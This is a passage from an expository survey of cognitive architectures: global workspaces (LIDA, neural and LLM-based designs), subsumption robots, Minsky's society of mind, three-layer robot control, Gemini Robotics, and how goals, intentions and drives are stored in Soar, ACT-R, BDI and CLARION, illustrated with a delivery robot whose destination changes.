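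Some of the evidence comes from brain scans. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues showed people words followed immediately by a scrambled image, which kept them from noticing the words. The unnoticed words produced activity only in the visual areas that recognise words. When people noticed the same words, activity also spread to parietal and prefrontal cortex. Baars counted more than a dozen replications. The scans fit the idea of a broadcast but do not show what the receiving areas do with the information.

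### Workspaces and blackboards

Baars traces the design to Newell and his co-workers, who showed that programs with different expertise could solve problems together by sharing a memory called a blackboard. In the simplest version, each program has to check the blackboard for changes, so a new entry cannot interrupt a program that is busy with something else. A global workspace instead sends its content to every module, which can prompt a module to start working.

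It is also harder for information to get into a workspace than onto a blackboard. *Mind the gap*, a paper on computational creativity, describes Baars's workspace as something like a blackboard that admits only information above a threshold of importance. Suppose the delivery robot's camera detects a blocked corridor. On a blackboard, any part can read this, but the steering routine may look too late. With a workspace, the steering routine receives the information as soon as it wins the competition to be broadcast, but otherwise may never receive it. The distinction is not sharp in practice, since some researchers use the two names interchangeably and a programmer can add alerts to a blackboard.

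### One cycle of LIDA

LIDA, developed by the computer scientist Stan Franklin and his colleagues, is a complete architecture based on Baars's theory. Its predecessor, IDA, matched US Navy sailors with new jobs. It negotiated with them by email and took account of regulations, travel and their preferences.

*The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011) divides LIDA's cycle into nine steps. Suppose a LIDA agent controls the delivery robot, and someone in the corridor calls out that the parcel is now for room 14.

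1. Perception: the agent recognises the words.
2. Buffering: their meaning enters a model of the current situation, along with the low battery and the people nearby.
3. Association: these contents bring up related memories, such as where room 14 is.
4. Competition: small programs called attention codelets search the model for whatever each was written to find, such as something new or urgent. A codelet that finds a match forms a coalition with it.
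5. Broadcast: the coalition with the highest activation wins, and its content goes to every module.
6. Recruitment: procedural memory responds with schemes that fit the broadcast. Each scheme consists of a situation, an action and an expected result.
7. Instantiation: the agent fills in the details, so a general scheme for driving to a room becomes "drive to room 14".
8. Selection: the action selection module picks one of the candidate behaviours.
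9. Action: the robot turns its wheels, and a new codelet starts watching for the expected result so that it can bring any failure into the workspace.

Madl and colleagues estimate from brain studies that in people the broadcast begins 200 to 280 milliseconds after a stimulus, and that selecting an action takes another 60 to 110. A whole cycle lasts about as long as five to eight ACT-R cycles. The modules run continuously, so one cycle can begin before the previous one has finished. The broadcast also determines what the agent learns, including which events it stores in memory.

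Some actions do not need the broadcast. In *Embodied Intelligence*, Kronsted, Kugele and colleagues (2022) describe alarms, which go straight from perception to procedural memory, as when a driver reacts to a danger before noticing it. They also propose a part that runs several well-practised actions in parallel, with each action triggering the next. A person can walk down an empty pavement this way while thinking about something else.

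### Learning what to write and what to read

In LIDA, programmers write the codelets and so decide much of what can win. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) describes neural networks that learn this selection through training. Each module's state is a list of numbers, as is each of the workspace's few slots. The modules communicate through attention, an operation that transformers (the networks behind language models) use to combine information from different places.

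In the write step, each slot produces a query from its present contents, and each module produces a key and a value from its state. The better a module's key matches a slot's query, the more of its value goes into that slot:

M ← softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

M contains the slots, Q contains their queries, and K and V contain the modules' keys and values. The number d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns each slot's match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If three modules match a slot with scores of 2, 1 and 0, they supply about 67%, 24% and 9% of the new content. The competition is soft, so even the weakest module has some influence. In a stricter version, only the *k* best matches can write. With *k* set to 2, the shares become about 73%, 27% and 0%.

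In the read step, the modules produce the queries and the slots produce the keys and values:

hₖ ← hₖ + Σⱼ sₖⱼ vⱼ

Here hₖ is the state of module k, vⱼ is the value from slot j, and sₖⱼ is a weight that depends on how well the module's query matches the slot. Every module can read every slot, but each weights the slots according to its own query. The modules then process what they have read, and the next step begins. If a hundred modules communicate directly, each step takes 10,000 comparisons, whereas communicating through five slots takes 500 for writing and 500 for reading.

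In one experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained networks to predict the paths of bouncing balls. They measured each network's prediction errors and how cleanly it assigned different balls to different modules, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Workspace slots | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| None (modules communicate in pairs) | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
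| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

A limited workspace helped a great deal here, but one that was too small was worse than having none. The gains were smaller on other tasks. When tracking an object that other objects sometimes hid, a transformer with a workspace was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary transformer, a gap barely larger than the reported variation. On pairs of Atari games, the workspace improved the median score by 11 to 13%.

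### Workspaces for language agents

Several designs from 2026 use language models as the modules. In Shang (2026), *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, each module is a language model with its own instructions, and the system works in rounds called cognitive ticks. An attention agent retrieves relevant memories, a generator proposes several thoughts, and a critic scores each one from −5 to +5. A "meta agent" then chooses a winner, which doesn't have to be the thought with the highest score, and decides whether to answer the user or think further. The winning thought enters short-term memory, and all the agents receive it on the next tick. The competition is much narrower than the one Baars described, because one agent writes all the candidates and another picks the winner.

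Such systems can get stuck repeating themselves, so Shang's design adjusts the generator's temperature, which sets how random its output is:

T = T₀ + αe^(−βH)

T₀ is the normal temperature, and α and β set the size and sensitivity of the adjustment. H is an entropy (a measure of spread) that falls when the winning thought clearly belongs to a single cluster of similar thoughts. The temperature then rises, which makes the generator's proposals more varied.

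The design also has a "Core Self", a fixed text meant to contain the system's ultimate objectives and ethical limits. The program adds it to the shared state at the start of every tick, so this stored goal never has to compete. (The example that Shang prints describes a curious, plain-spoken character and sets no task.)

*Cognibit* (2026), a design for a social game with AI "twins" of its players, has a more literal contest. Every tenth of a second, each module scores the importance of its content. The emotion module's score, for instance, is 0.2 plus 0.8 times the emotional intensity. The program then normalises the scores, and the highest wins if it is above 0.7. Otherwise the program tries to combine the top three candidates. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) borrows only the pattern of competing and broadcasting, and uses it to monitor which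 of an agent's tools are working.

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review that compares older mechanisms with their modern counterparts, finds that Shang's design keeps LIDA's broadcast but does not learn from outcomes which content to admit. Other systems learn which agents or connections to keep active, but they do not learn how to choose between competing pieces of content.

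### What happens without the workspace

*A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (Kanai, 2026) proposes that part of a network, whatever its label, is a workspace only if the rest of the network can drive it and the activity it sends back affects the rest.

Removing the workspace is an obvious way to test for such a difference. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, 2025) did this with small agents in a grid world. The agents saw two brief cues, moved around an empty room, and then reported one cue and later the other. Averaged over 20 separately trained copies, they got both reports right in 99.5% of trials with all four workspace slots, 28.1% with two, and 0% with none. Agents built without a workspace took the correct action on about 16% of steps, compared with 91% for agents that had one.

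Some of this was inevitable, because Phua sent the cues only through the workspace. The other agents never received them and could only guess. The result with two slots is more informative, because the cues could still get in but distracting input displaced them sooner. New content also didn't compete for entry. It went into the first empty slot or, if all were full, overwrote a fixed one. The study therefore tests a small shared memory more than a competitive workspace.

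Phua also found that the workspace spread errors. Adding random noise to the slots cut the accuracy of reports from 100% to 75%, even though the noise was only 4% as large as the signal. Agents with an extra self-monitoring module stayed above 80% even when the noise was half as large as the signal. They remained robust with that module switched off, so at least part of the protection must have come from something else in their design or training.

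### Testing what a broadcast does

A system can depend on its workspace without combining information in the way Baars described. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a network in which one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. When the network is asked where the football is, the object module may broadcast the holder's name, and the location module then looks up where that person is. The paper calls this recombination. Alternatively, the object module's message may already contain the answer, and the location module only passes it on, which the paper calls relay. In both cases the network answers correctly, and cutting the channel makes it fail.

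To tell these apart, He and Wu built AFGW, a language model with only 6.9 million parameters, in which they could trace every route between modules. It answers questions about small worlds of four objects, four people and four places. Its four modules are recurrent, meaning that each carries a private state from one round to the next. One module reads only records of who holds what, and another reads only records of where people are. The other two have no records to read and only compete for the workspace.

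AFGW takes four rounds to produce each token, a word or piece of a word. In every round, each module writes a packet of information, and the packets compete with one another and with an empty "null" option. The broadcast is a weighted mixture:

b = Σₑ πₑpₑ

Here pₑ is the packet from module e and πₑ is its weight. The four packet weights and the null option's weight add up to 1. If the null option takes 0.6, the packets share the remaining 0.4 and the broadcast is weak. The model can therefore learn to send little when the modules have nothing useful to share. Every module receives the same broadcast before it next reads its memory. The part that produces the answer cannot read the workspace directly. He and Wu trained the model only on final answers, then ran four tests.

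1. They switched off the workspace. The main models had answered 98% of the questions that needed both memories, and this fell by 69 to 78 percentage points. Accuracy on questions that needed one memory fell by at most 2.3 points.
2. They transplanted a packet. In the original world, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second world, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu ran the model on the original world but replaced the object module's packet with its packet from the second world. Ignoring the packet would give "room", relaying the second world's answer would give "kitchen", and looking up Bill in the original world would give "hospital". The models gave the "hospital" type of answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases, or 97.2%, compared with 0.4% without the transplant.
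3. They changed what the location module looked up. When they left the transplanted packet in place but restored the module's original memory queries, the original answer came back in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they used the original broadcast with the altered queries, they got the transplant's answer in 2,047. The broadcast was acting almost entirely by changing which record the module retrieved.
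4. They sent one packet to three modules, in a version of the model where these knew people's locations, colours and access rights. All three combined it correctly with their own knowledge in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without the transplant.

He and Wu had also tried the transplant on networks that could only relay information or only recombine it, and it identified the computation correctly in all 4,096 cases. This is strong evidence that the modules in AFGW use what they receive. It is weaker evidence for the competition, because the modules still recombined information when He and Wu fixed every weight at one fifth. The modules also recombined information in a version that replaced the broadcast with messages between individual modules.

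### How a network bypasses its own broadcast

He and Wu trained two more models with four modules, four rounds and a competitive broadcast, but allowed one module to read all the records and let the output read the workspace directly. Both models answered every test question correctly. When He and Wu blocked everything the modules received from the workspace, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct. Replacing the broadcast with one from a different input changed no answers. The module with all the records had learned to find the holder and then the location by itself, and the modules made almost no use of the broadcast.

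AFGW avoids this bypass by dividing the records between modules and keeping the output away from the workspace. Even then, training determines what the modules send. He and Wu compared two models that differed only in their training data. For one, they scrambled the answering module's records during training so that it could not learn to rely on them. That model relayed the other module's answer in 511 of 512 transplants, whereas the model trained on unscrambled records recombined the information in all 512. Both models were highly accurate but failed without the workspace.

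Removing a workspace can also understate its importance. In two models with a second route between the modules, switching off the workspace reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. But transplanted packets changed 76 and 134 answers to the ones that recombination predicts, while random noise of the same size changed 3 and 2. The models were therefore using the workspace, although they performed almost as well without it.

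Researchers can run similar tests on networks without a purpose-built workspace. He and Wu had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model, generate a name and later look it up in a table of codes. Transplanting the model's internal representation of another name raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) altered internal representations of concepts in models that process both images and text, which redirected answers that took several steps of reasoning.

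### When a new destination loses

Suppose the delivery robot uses a workspace like *Cognibit*'s. Its speech module has recognised "go to room 14" and given the message a score of 0.75, but the battery monitor has given its warning 0.9, so the workspace broadcasts the warning. The robot goes to its charger and then to room 12, because the route planner never received the new destination. An engineer who checked the speech module would find the correct room number there.

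The request may win a later round if it is still active. If it fades first, it has no effect, and a LIDA agent would not store it as an event, because the agent learns from what is broadcast. Even after the request is broadcast, the robot may continue to room 12 if that trip has become a well-practised sequence.

The designer could give changes of destination a higher score, though frequent changes might then keep the battery warning out of the workspace. The designer could also add the current destination to every broadcast, as Shang's program does with the Core Self. The destination would then always reach the steering module, but the module might still not use it.

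An engineer could use He and Wu's transplant to check whether the destination in the broadcast is a controllable goal, by replacing "room 12" with "room 14" from another trip. The destination is a controllable goal if the steering module looks up room 14 on its own map and drives there as capably as before. If the robot still goes to room 12, the steering module may be following its old route.

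## Layered robots and the society of mind: behaviour without a central controller

Soar, ACT-R and the workspace designs all have one place where information comes together before the system acts. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky, both at MIT, proposed doing without it. Brooks built mobile robots out of layers that each connect sensors to motors. Minsky, one of the founders of AI, described the human mind as a society of simple agents with no central controller. In both designs, the whole system can appear to have a purpose that none of its parts has.

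### Layers instead of stages

Most roboticists of the time divided a robot's program into three stages, which Gat (1998) describes in *On Three-Layer Architectures*. A sensing system built a model of the world, a planner used it to make a plan, and an execution system carried out the plan. Planning was slow, so the world could change before the plan was ready. If one step went wrong, the robot carried on with the remaining steps even though they no longer suited the situation. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome", because somebody had to run after the robot and press its emergency stop.

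In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divided a robot's control program by what the robot should be able to do. He listed eight levels of competence, starting with avoiding contact with objects (level 0), wandering (level 1) and exploring (level 2), and ending with reasoning about how objects behave. The engineer first builds a complete robot that can do level 0, debugs it and never alters it again. A second layer then adds level 1, and later layers add the higher levels. Each new layer can read signals inside the layers below and replace some of them with its own. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture.

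A layer consists of small modules that send messages to each other along fixed wires. They have no shared memory or central model of the world, and messages often get lost. A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways. It can suppress a module's input, replacing the usual signal with a different one for a set time, or inhibit a module's output, blocking the signal without replacing it.

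### Two layers, signal by signal

These are the main modules in the first two layers of Brooks's robot.

| Layer | Module | What it receives | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sonar | Echoes from twelve sensors | A map of nearby obstacles |
| 0 | Collide | The map | "Halt", if something is dead ahead |
| 0 | Feelforce | The map | One combined force away from the obstacles |
| 0 | Runaway | The force | A command to move away, if the force is large |
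| 0 | Turn, then Forward | Commands and "halt" | Signals to the motors |
| 1 | Wander | Nothing | A new heading every ten seconds or so |
| 1 | Avoid | The heading and the force | A command that replaces Runaway's |

A person walks up to the robot while only layer 0 is running. Feelforce treats every obstacle on the map as a push that weakens with the square of the distance, and adds the pushes together. Once the total is large enough, Runaway sends a command to Turn, which rotates the robot on the spot. Forward then drives it away from the person. If the robot heads straight towards a wall, Collide sends "halt" to Forward, which stops the wheels.

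Layer 1 gives the robot somewhere to go. Say that Wander produces a heading of due north, and that there is a box one metre away, 30 degrees to the right of that heading. Avoid treats the heading as a pull and adds the push it gets from Feelforce. If the pull has a strength of 1 and the push a strength of 0.5 (illustrative numbers), the sum is

(0, 1) + (−0.25, −0.43) = (−0.25, 0.57)

where the first number in each pair points east and the second north. The robot sets off about 24 degrees to the left of north. With the box two metres away the push would be a quarter as strong and the detour only 4 degrees.

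Avoid sends its commands to the same input of Turn that Runaway uses, and its wire suppresses Runaway's messages. Runaway continues to produce commands, but they do not reach Turn. If Avoid breaks down and stops sending commands, the suppression soon lapses and Runaway's commands reach Turn again. The robot can no longer wander, but it still gets out of people's way. Collide can stop the robot whichever layer is steering.

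This arrangement avoids much of the integration problem because each layer uses only the information it needs, and no part has to collect all the information before the robot can move. The drawback is that the wiring fixes in advance which layer prevails.

### What the robots did

Brooks's robot spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although the people there were careful to move slowly. With only layer 0 running, it found a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doors or between rows of disk drives. Its behavioural goal is well described as keeping clear of things, but nothing in the robot represented an empty space.

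The partly built layer 2, by contrast, had a module called Pathplan, which received a goal as an angle to turn and a distance to travel. During a trip, Pathplan's headings suppressed the random ones from Wander, while the lower layers steered the robot round obstacles as before. In a simulation, Brooks gave this layer the goal of following two corridors, one after the other. The robot followed both, with small errors in its movements, and went round an obstacle on the way. So a subsumption robot can have a stored goal, and even a controllable one, if an engineer adds a layer that holds it.

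Another module, Look, filtered out poor candidates before they reached Pathplan, but faulty sonar readings sometimes still put the goal on the far side of a wall. The robot then drove up to the wall until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out, and then Avoid stopped sending commands. The robot stood still until a module that responded to idleness started a search for a new corridor.

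The most ambitious subsumption robot was Herbert, which Jonathan Connell programmed in the late 1980s to collect empty soda cans from offices. Some of its parts communicated only through their effects on the world. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and made the arm reach for a can once the wheels stopped turning, without receiving any message that the robot had arrived. In 1998, Gat still considered Herbert's abilities impressive, and no later subsumption robot had matched it, but Gat found no record of it ever completing a whole retrieval without a mistake.

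### Minsky's society of agents

Minsky's theory also came out of work on a robot. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces it to a machine that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built around the end of the 1960s to copy structures made of children's blocks. The robot needed hundreds of small programs, and no method of seeing was reliable by itself.

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky explains his theory with the example of a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder is in control, but the task is too complicated for one agent, so Builder calls on others. One of these, Add, puts a new block on top, and it needs further agents to find a block, grasp it and move the arm. Whenever an agent turns out to need intelligence, Minsky replaces it with a group of simpler ones. Otherwise the theory would leave intelligence unexplained, like the nineteenth-century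 chess machine that had a person hidden inside.

Minsky uses the word "agency" for a group of agents seen from outside, in terms of what the group accomplishes. Builder seems to know how to build towers when seen this way, though as an agent it is just a few switches that turn other agents on and off. An onlooker would predict the child's next move by assuming that Builder's goal is a tower, but there might be nothing among the switches that represents a tower.

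Other agents in the theory do store goals. Singh describes what Minsky called difference-engines, which compare the present situation with a desired one and turn on methods that reduce the difference. Singh suggests that the mind could be seen as full of these machines, at every level. A person would then have many small stored goals, and the question would be which prevails.

Minsky answers by adding a second agent, Wrecker, which knocks towers down. Wrecker and Builder both work under Play-with-Blocks, which competes with agents such as Play-with-Dolls. All of these belong to Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. In his example, the tower is already high enough for Wrecker to smash, but Builder is still trying to make it higher. The longer they conflict, the weaker Play-with-Blocks becomes, and the less it can suppress Play-with-Dolls. If the conflict continues, Play weakens too, and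 Eat or Sleep may take over.

Nygren's *Glossary of Terms*, which collects definitions from the book, lists this as the principle of non-compromise. There is no compromise between Builder and Wrecker, although a system that combined the preferences of its parts might make one. In Singh's version of the principle, a managing agent can respond to a conflict by bringing in a third agent that approaches the problem differently. A tie in Soar also leads to further processing, but the tie does not displace the task that produced it.

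In Minsky's account, a child may leave the blocks for lunch without being any hungrier than five minutes earlier. The change came from a conflict over a tower between other agents in the child's mind, not from the agent Eat. No single agent's state determines what the child pursues, so the child's goal can't be located in any one of them, even if each has a clear goal of its own.

No one knows how well this describes real children. Singh found that few people had tried to implement much of the theory, partly because Minsky presented it in fragments scattered through the book. One partial attempt Singh mentions is a programming language by Brooks, which turned programs into networks of very simple machines. Brooks's robots show that such networks can control a body, but they do not test Minsky's account of how conflicts end.

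### Why layers became hard to add

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who experimented with subsumption in 1991, complain in a passage quoted by Gat that the architecture is not modular enough. Brooks had expected engineers to add layers without changing the finished ones, but Hartley and Pipitone found that higher layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so engineers cannot design the layers separately. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle can mean redesigning the whole controller. If someone rebuilt Turn to accept wheel speeds instead of headings, for example, the messages from Avoid would stop making sense. The lower layers lack the kind of interface that protects the inner workings of a software module.

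Hartley and Pipitone also objected that a low-level behaviour sometimes ought to override a high-level one. They found, too, that communicating through the world often failed, because very similar situations could call for different responses. For example, Herbert's wheels might stop because there was a can in front of the robot or because the robot was stuck.

The lack of memory was also a problem. A smooth wall can reflect a sonar pulse away from the robot, so the wall seems to vanish. Gat points out that a robot would do well to remember that a wall was there a moment ago, but purely reactive designs kept such memories to a minimum because they could become outdated. Planning a long route without memory is even harder, because most of the route is out of range of the sensors.

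Some engineers kept the layers but changed how they were connected. In Tooth, a small robot completed in 1989, the higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of overriding their results. Tooth collected polystyrene cups and took them to a light bulb, using two processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. Tooth and a similar outdoor robot, Rocky III, ran dozens of trials without failing, though Gat concedes that Herbert's task was harder.

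However, neither robot was what Gat calls "taskable". Tooth reliably pursued cups, but it had no part in which an operator could specify a different job, so changing its job meant rewriting its control program.

### Controller, sequencer and deliberator

Around 1991, at least three groups reached much the same solution. They kept fast reactions at the bottom, put a planner at the top and added a layer between them. The names below come from Gat's version, ATLANTIS.

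| Layer | What it does | What it remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Runs fast feedback loops, such as following a wall | As little as possible, and only briefly |
| Sequencer | Chooses which loop to run and with what settings | What has happened so far |
| Deliberator | Makes plans and does other slow searches | Predictions about the future |

The layers run at the same time, so the robot can keep moving while the deliberator is still working. In Gat's design, the controller may fail, but it must detect when it has failed so that the sequencer can try something else. On his robot Alfred, the controller turned the robot away from an obstacle on one side. If the obstacle was straight ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing left or right, so the sequencer chose.

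Alfred competed in a 1993 contest in which robots had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. The robots had a map but were not given their starting position. Alfred's controller found a wall and followed it, while the sequencer recorded the turns. The deliberator compared this record with the map until only one location fitted, then planned routes for the search and the delivery. Alfred was the only robot to complete the task, although it could not detect a coffeepot and someone had to tell it when it was near one.

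One person had written all the contest-specific code in three days, and the planner used only exhaustive search. Gat concludes that the sequencer makes it possible to control a robot with very simple algorithms. Success in a single contest could reflect the programmer's skill as much as the architecture, but the design had also worked on several other robots, and by 1998 Gat was calling it the de facto standard.

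A three-layer robot has a place to store a destination, but overwriting the destination may not change the robot's behaviour immediately. In a related architecture called 3T, the planner gives the sequencer plans to carry out, so a new destination takes effect once the planner has issued a new plan. In ATLANTIS, the sequencer usually queries the planner when it needs an answer, so a new destination entered only in the planner would have no effect until the next query.

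### Reasoning models and motor models

Many of today's robots divide the work in a similar way, with trained networks in place of handwritten code. The technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system with two models. An orchestrator plans the job, can use tools such as web search, and sends written instructions to a vision-language-action model, which uses them and camera images to produce the robot's movements. In the report's example of packing a suitcase for a trip to London, the orchestrator might look up the weather and then instruct the action model to put a raincoat in the case.

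The orchestrator does the work of Gat's deliberator and much of the sequencer's. The action model does more than his controller did, because it can write out its reasoning in words before it moves. The two models communicate in ordinary language, so the robot is taskable in a way that Tooth was not, and anyone can give it a new job by typing a sentence.

The product page for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives scores for how much of a task the action model completes. The model scored 0.83 in conditions like those of its training, 0.81 when the scene looked different and 0.76 when the instructions were unfamiliar. It scored 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 on tasks that needed new movements. Unfamiliar instructions therefore lowered the score much less than new movements did. The scores do not show whether a robot pursued the wrong outcome or pursued the right one clumsily, so we cannot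 use them to judge whether the instruction controls the goal.

Gemini Robotics 2 followed in July 2026 and can control the whole body of a humanoid robot. Constantin (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that a reasoning model still plans the longer jobs and an action model carries out the movements. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates for a humanoid called Apollo, fitted with two kinds of hand.

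| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Picking things up from a table | 68.4% |
| Picking things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Closing or opening a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

The requirements of each of these tasks are easy to state, and the low scores are mostly for delicate finger work. The weak point here is dexterity, whereas Brooks's robots were weak at planning. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer action model in November with improved dexterity, reliability and safety.

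The two designs also differ in where a safety stop could come from. Brooks put "halt" in the lowest layer, where it worked even if everything above had failed. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the new reasoning model as a large advance in understanding video, so a designer might have it stop the robot when a person comes near. The model could consider more of the situation than Collide did, but the stop would work only if the model was fast enough and correct.

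A goal in such a robot exists simultaneously in the user's request, the orchestrator's current instruction, and perhaps the action model's written reasoning. If the user changes the request while the robot is reaching for the raincoat, the arm may well finish the movement first.

### A delivery robot with no destination to edit

An engineer could build the opening section's delivery robot entirely in the style of Brooks's first two layers. The lowest layer avoids people and furniture, the next follows the corridor, and the top one turns towards a bright lamp and stops underneath it. If there is a lamp over the door of room 12, the robot goes there every time, so reaching room 12 looks like its behavioural goal.

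When the parcel turns out to be for room 14, the robot has no stored destination to overwrite. Somebody can move the lamp to room 14, and the robot will go there just as capably, but this changes the building, not the robot. It also shows that the robot was heading for the lamp rather than the room. If the two doors had lamps of different colours, the engineer could control the destination by changing the filter on the robot's light sensor, much as turning a thermostat's dial controls the temperature.

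Changing the robot's destination is harder without lamps. Suppose the robot stops at room 12 only because that doorway is the widest, and the echoes from it are enough to make the robot turn. Its destination then depends on the sonar's range, the threshold for turning and how long one layer suppresses another. These settings also keep the robot off the walls, so the engineer might retune them until the robot stopped at room 14 and find that it now scraped the door frames.

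The robot needs a separate layer to monitor its battery. When the charge is low, this layer suppresses the others and steers the robot to its charger. The robot will turn back even if it is a metre from the right door, because no module receives both the charge and the distance left to travel. The engineer can add a module that receives both, but will have to add another for the next pair of facts that the robot must consider together.

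## Goals, intentions and drives as separate components of a program

A robot made only of Brooks's layers has no stored goal that anyone can overwrite. Most hand-built architectures do store goals, which may be entries in working memory or intentions that the program keeps until it has grounds to drop them. Others choose between goals using drives, which are numbers that rise and fall with the system's needs. An engineer who knows the design can usually find the right entry and change it. Whether this changes the system's behaviour depends on which other parts use the entry and what the system has learned in the meantime.

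### Goal entries in Soar and ACT-R

Soar keeps its current goals in working memory, but as Laird explains, the architecture has no predefined structure for them. A goal is an ordinary item that some of the rules test. In one of Laird's examples, a robot has to pick something up. A rule proposes driving forward when working memory contains that goal and the object is in view, straight ahead and out of reach, with nothing in the way. Without rules of this kind, the item would have no effect. The programmer could call it "target" or "errand" instead, and the program would behave the same as long as the rules used the same name.

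Suppose the delivery robot runs on Soar and someone changes its destination entry from room 12 to room 14. Soar immediately withdraws any proposal that depended on room 12, because the proposal's conditions no longer hold. But if an operator has already stored a route to room 12, the route stays in working memory until another operator removes it. The programmer needs a rule that proposes replanning when the stored route doesn't lead to the current destination. Without this rule, the robot may continue to room 12. Adding it makes the destination a controllable goal without changing the architecture.

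Soar can also keep long-term goals in semantic memory. Rules cannot match a goal stored there until the agent retrieves it, so editing the goal has no effect until the next retrieval.

ACT-R has a dedicated goal buffer, which makes the goal entry easier to find, but the buffer may not contain everything that determines what the agent pursues. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) describes a small teaching model of an agent that is hungry, thirsty or both. In the ACT-R version, the goal buffer records which of these is true, and three rules make the agent eat, drink or stop. If the agent is both hungry and thirsty, it eats first because the eating rule has a higher utility. The goal buffer does not record this priority, so someone who wanted the agent to drink first would have to change the utilities.

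Replaced goals can also remain in memory. When ACT-R clears a buffer, it stores the contents in declarative memory, and Laird notes that Soar's episodic memory automatically records changes to working memory. If the robot stops at its charger and then looks up where it was going, it could retrieve room 12 even though someone had since changed the destination. Recent use makes a memory easier to retrieve, which might favour the old destination.

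### Intentions and when to drop them

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who intends to visit a friend on Saturday stops weighing other ways to spend the day, starts working out how to get there and turns down invitations that would clash. This saves effort, because people don't have time to keep reconsidering everything.

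In the early 1990s, the computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed a formal account of programs that work this way. A belief-desire-intention program, or BDI program, stores its beliefs about the world separately from its desires, which are outcomes it favours and which may conflict. Its intentions are the desires it has committed itself to, together with plans for achieving them. The plans usually come from a library that a programmer has written. A typical program repeats this loop:

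1. Update the beliefs from sensors and messages.
2. Work out which desires are relevant, given those beliefs.
3. Adopt some of them as intentions, leaving out any that clash with existing ones.
4. Choose a plan from the library for each new intention.
5. Carry out the next step of a plan.
6. Drop any intention that meets the conditions for giving it up.

Rao and Georgeff compared several policies for the last step. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it believes success is impossible, and an open-minded agent gives up if it loses the underlying desire. The table shows what a delivery robot on its way to room 12 would do under each policy. In the first case, a message replaces its desire to reach room 12 with a desire to reach room 14.

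| Policy | The parcel is now for room 14 | Room 12 has been bricked up |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Goes to room 12 first | Keeps trying to reach room 12 |
| Single-minded | Goes to room 12 first | Gives up |
| Open-minded | Heads for room 14 | Gives up |

The same edit to the robot's desires redirects only the open-minded robot straight away. An engineer could redirect all three robots by overwriting the intention instead, as long as the program also discarded the old plan. The goal is easy to locate in a BDI program, but it is stored in both the desires and the intentions, and the commitment policy determines whether a change in one reaches the other.

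An open-minded agent spends time reconsidering its plans. If this adds 20 seconds to every trip and a needless visit to room 12 wastes a minute, it saves time overall only when the destination changes on more than one trip in three. David Kinny and Georgeff found a similar trade-off in 1991, in a simulated world where targets appeared and vanished. Agents that finished each plan before reconsidering tended to do better when the world changed slowly, and agents that reconsidered after every step tended to do better when it changed fast.

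Some BDI programs also learn. In *Reinforcement Learning at the Cognitive Level*, Sacharny, Henderson and colleagues describe one for drones that fly in shared air lanes, where each drone has to adapt to weather and congestion.

### Drives that choose the goal

A BDI program needs someone to supply its desires, or at least rules for generating them. Two other architectures, CLARION and Psi, use drives, such as hunger or the need for company, to calculate which goal to pursue. The cognitive scientist Ron Sun developed CLARION. Psi is a theory by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, which Joscha Bach turned into a program called MicroPsi. A drive measures how pressing a need is and doesn't describe an outcome, so it is closer to an evaluator than to a stored goal.

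In CLARION, the strength of a drive is

strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The deficit is how far the need is from being satisfied. The stimulus is how relevant the present situation is to the need, so hunger is stronger when there is food nearby. The gain and baseline are settings that can differ between agents. Each possible goal is scored by multiplying the strength of each drive by the goal's relevance to that drive and adding up the results. The agent is more likely to choose goals with higher scores.

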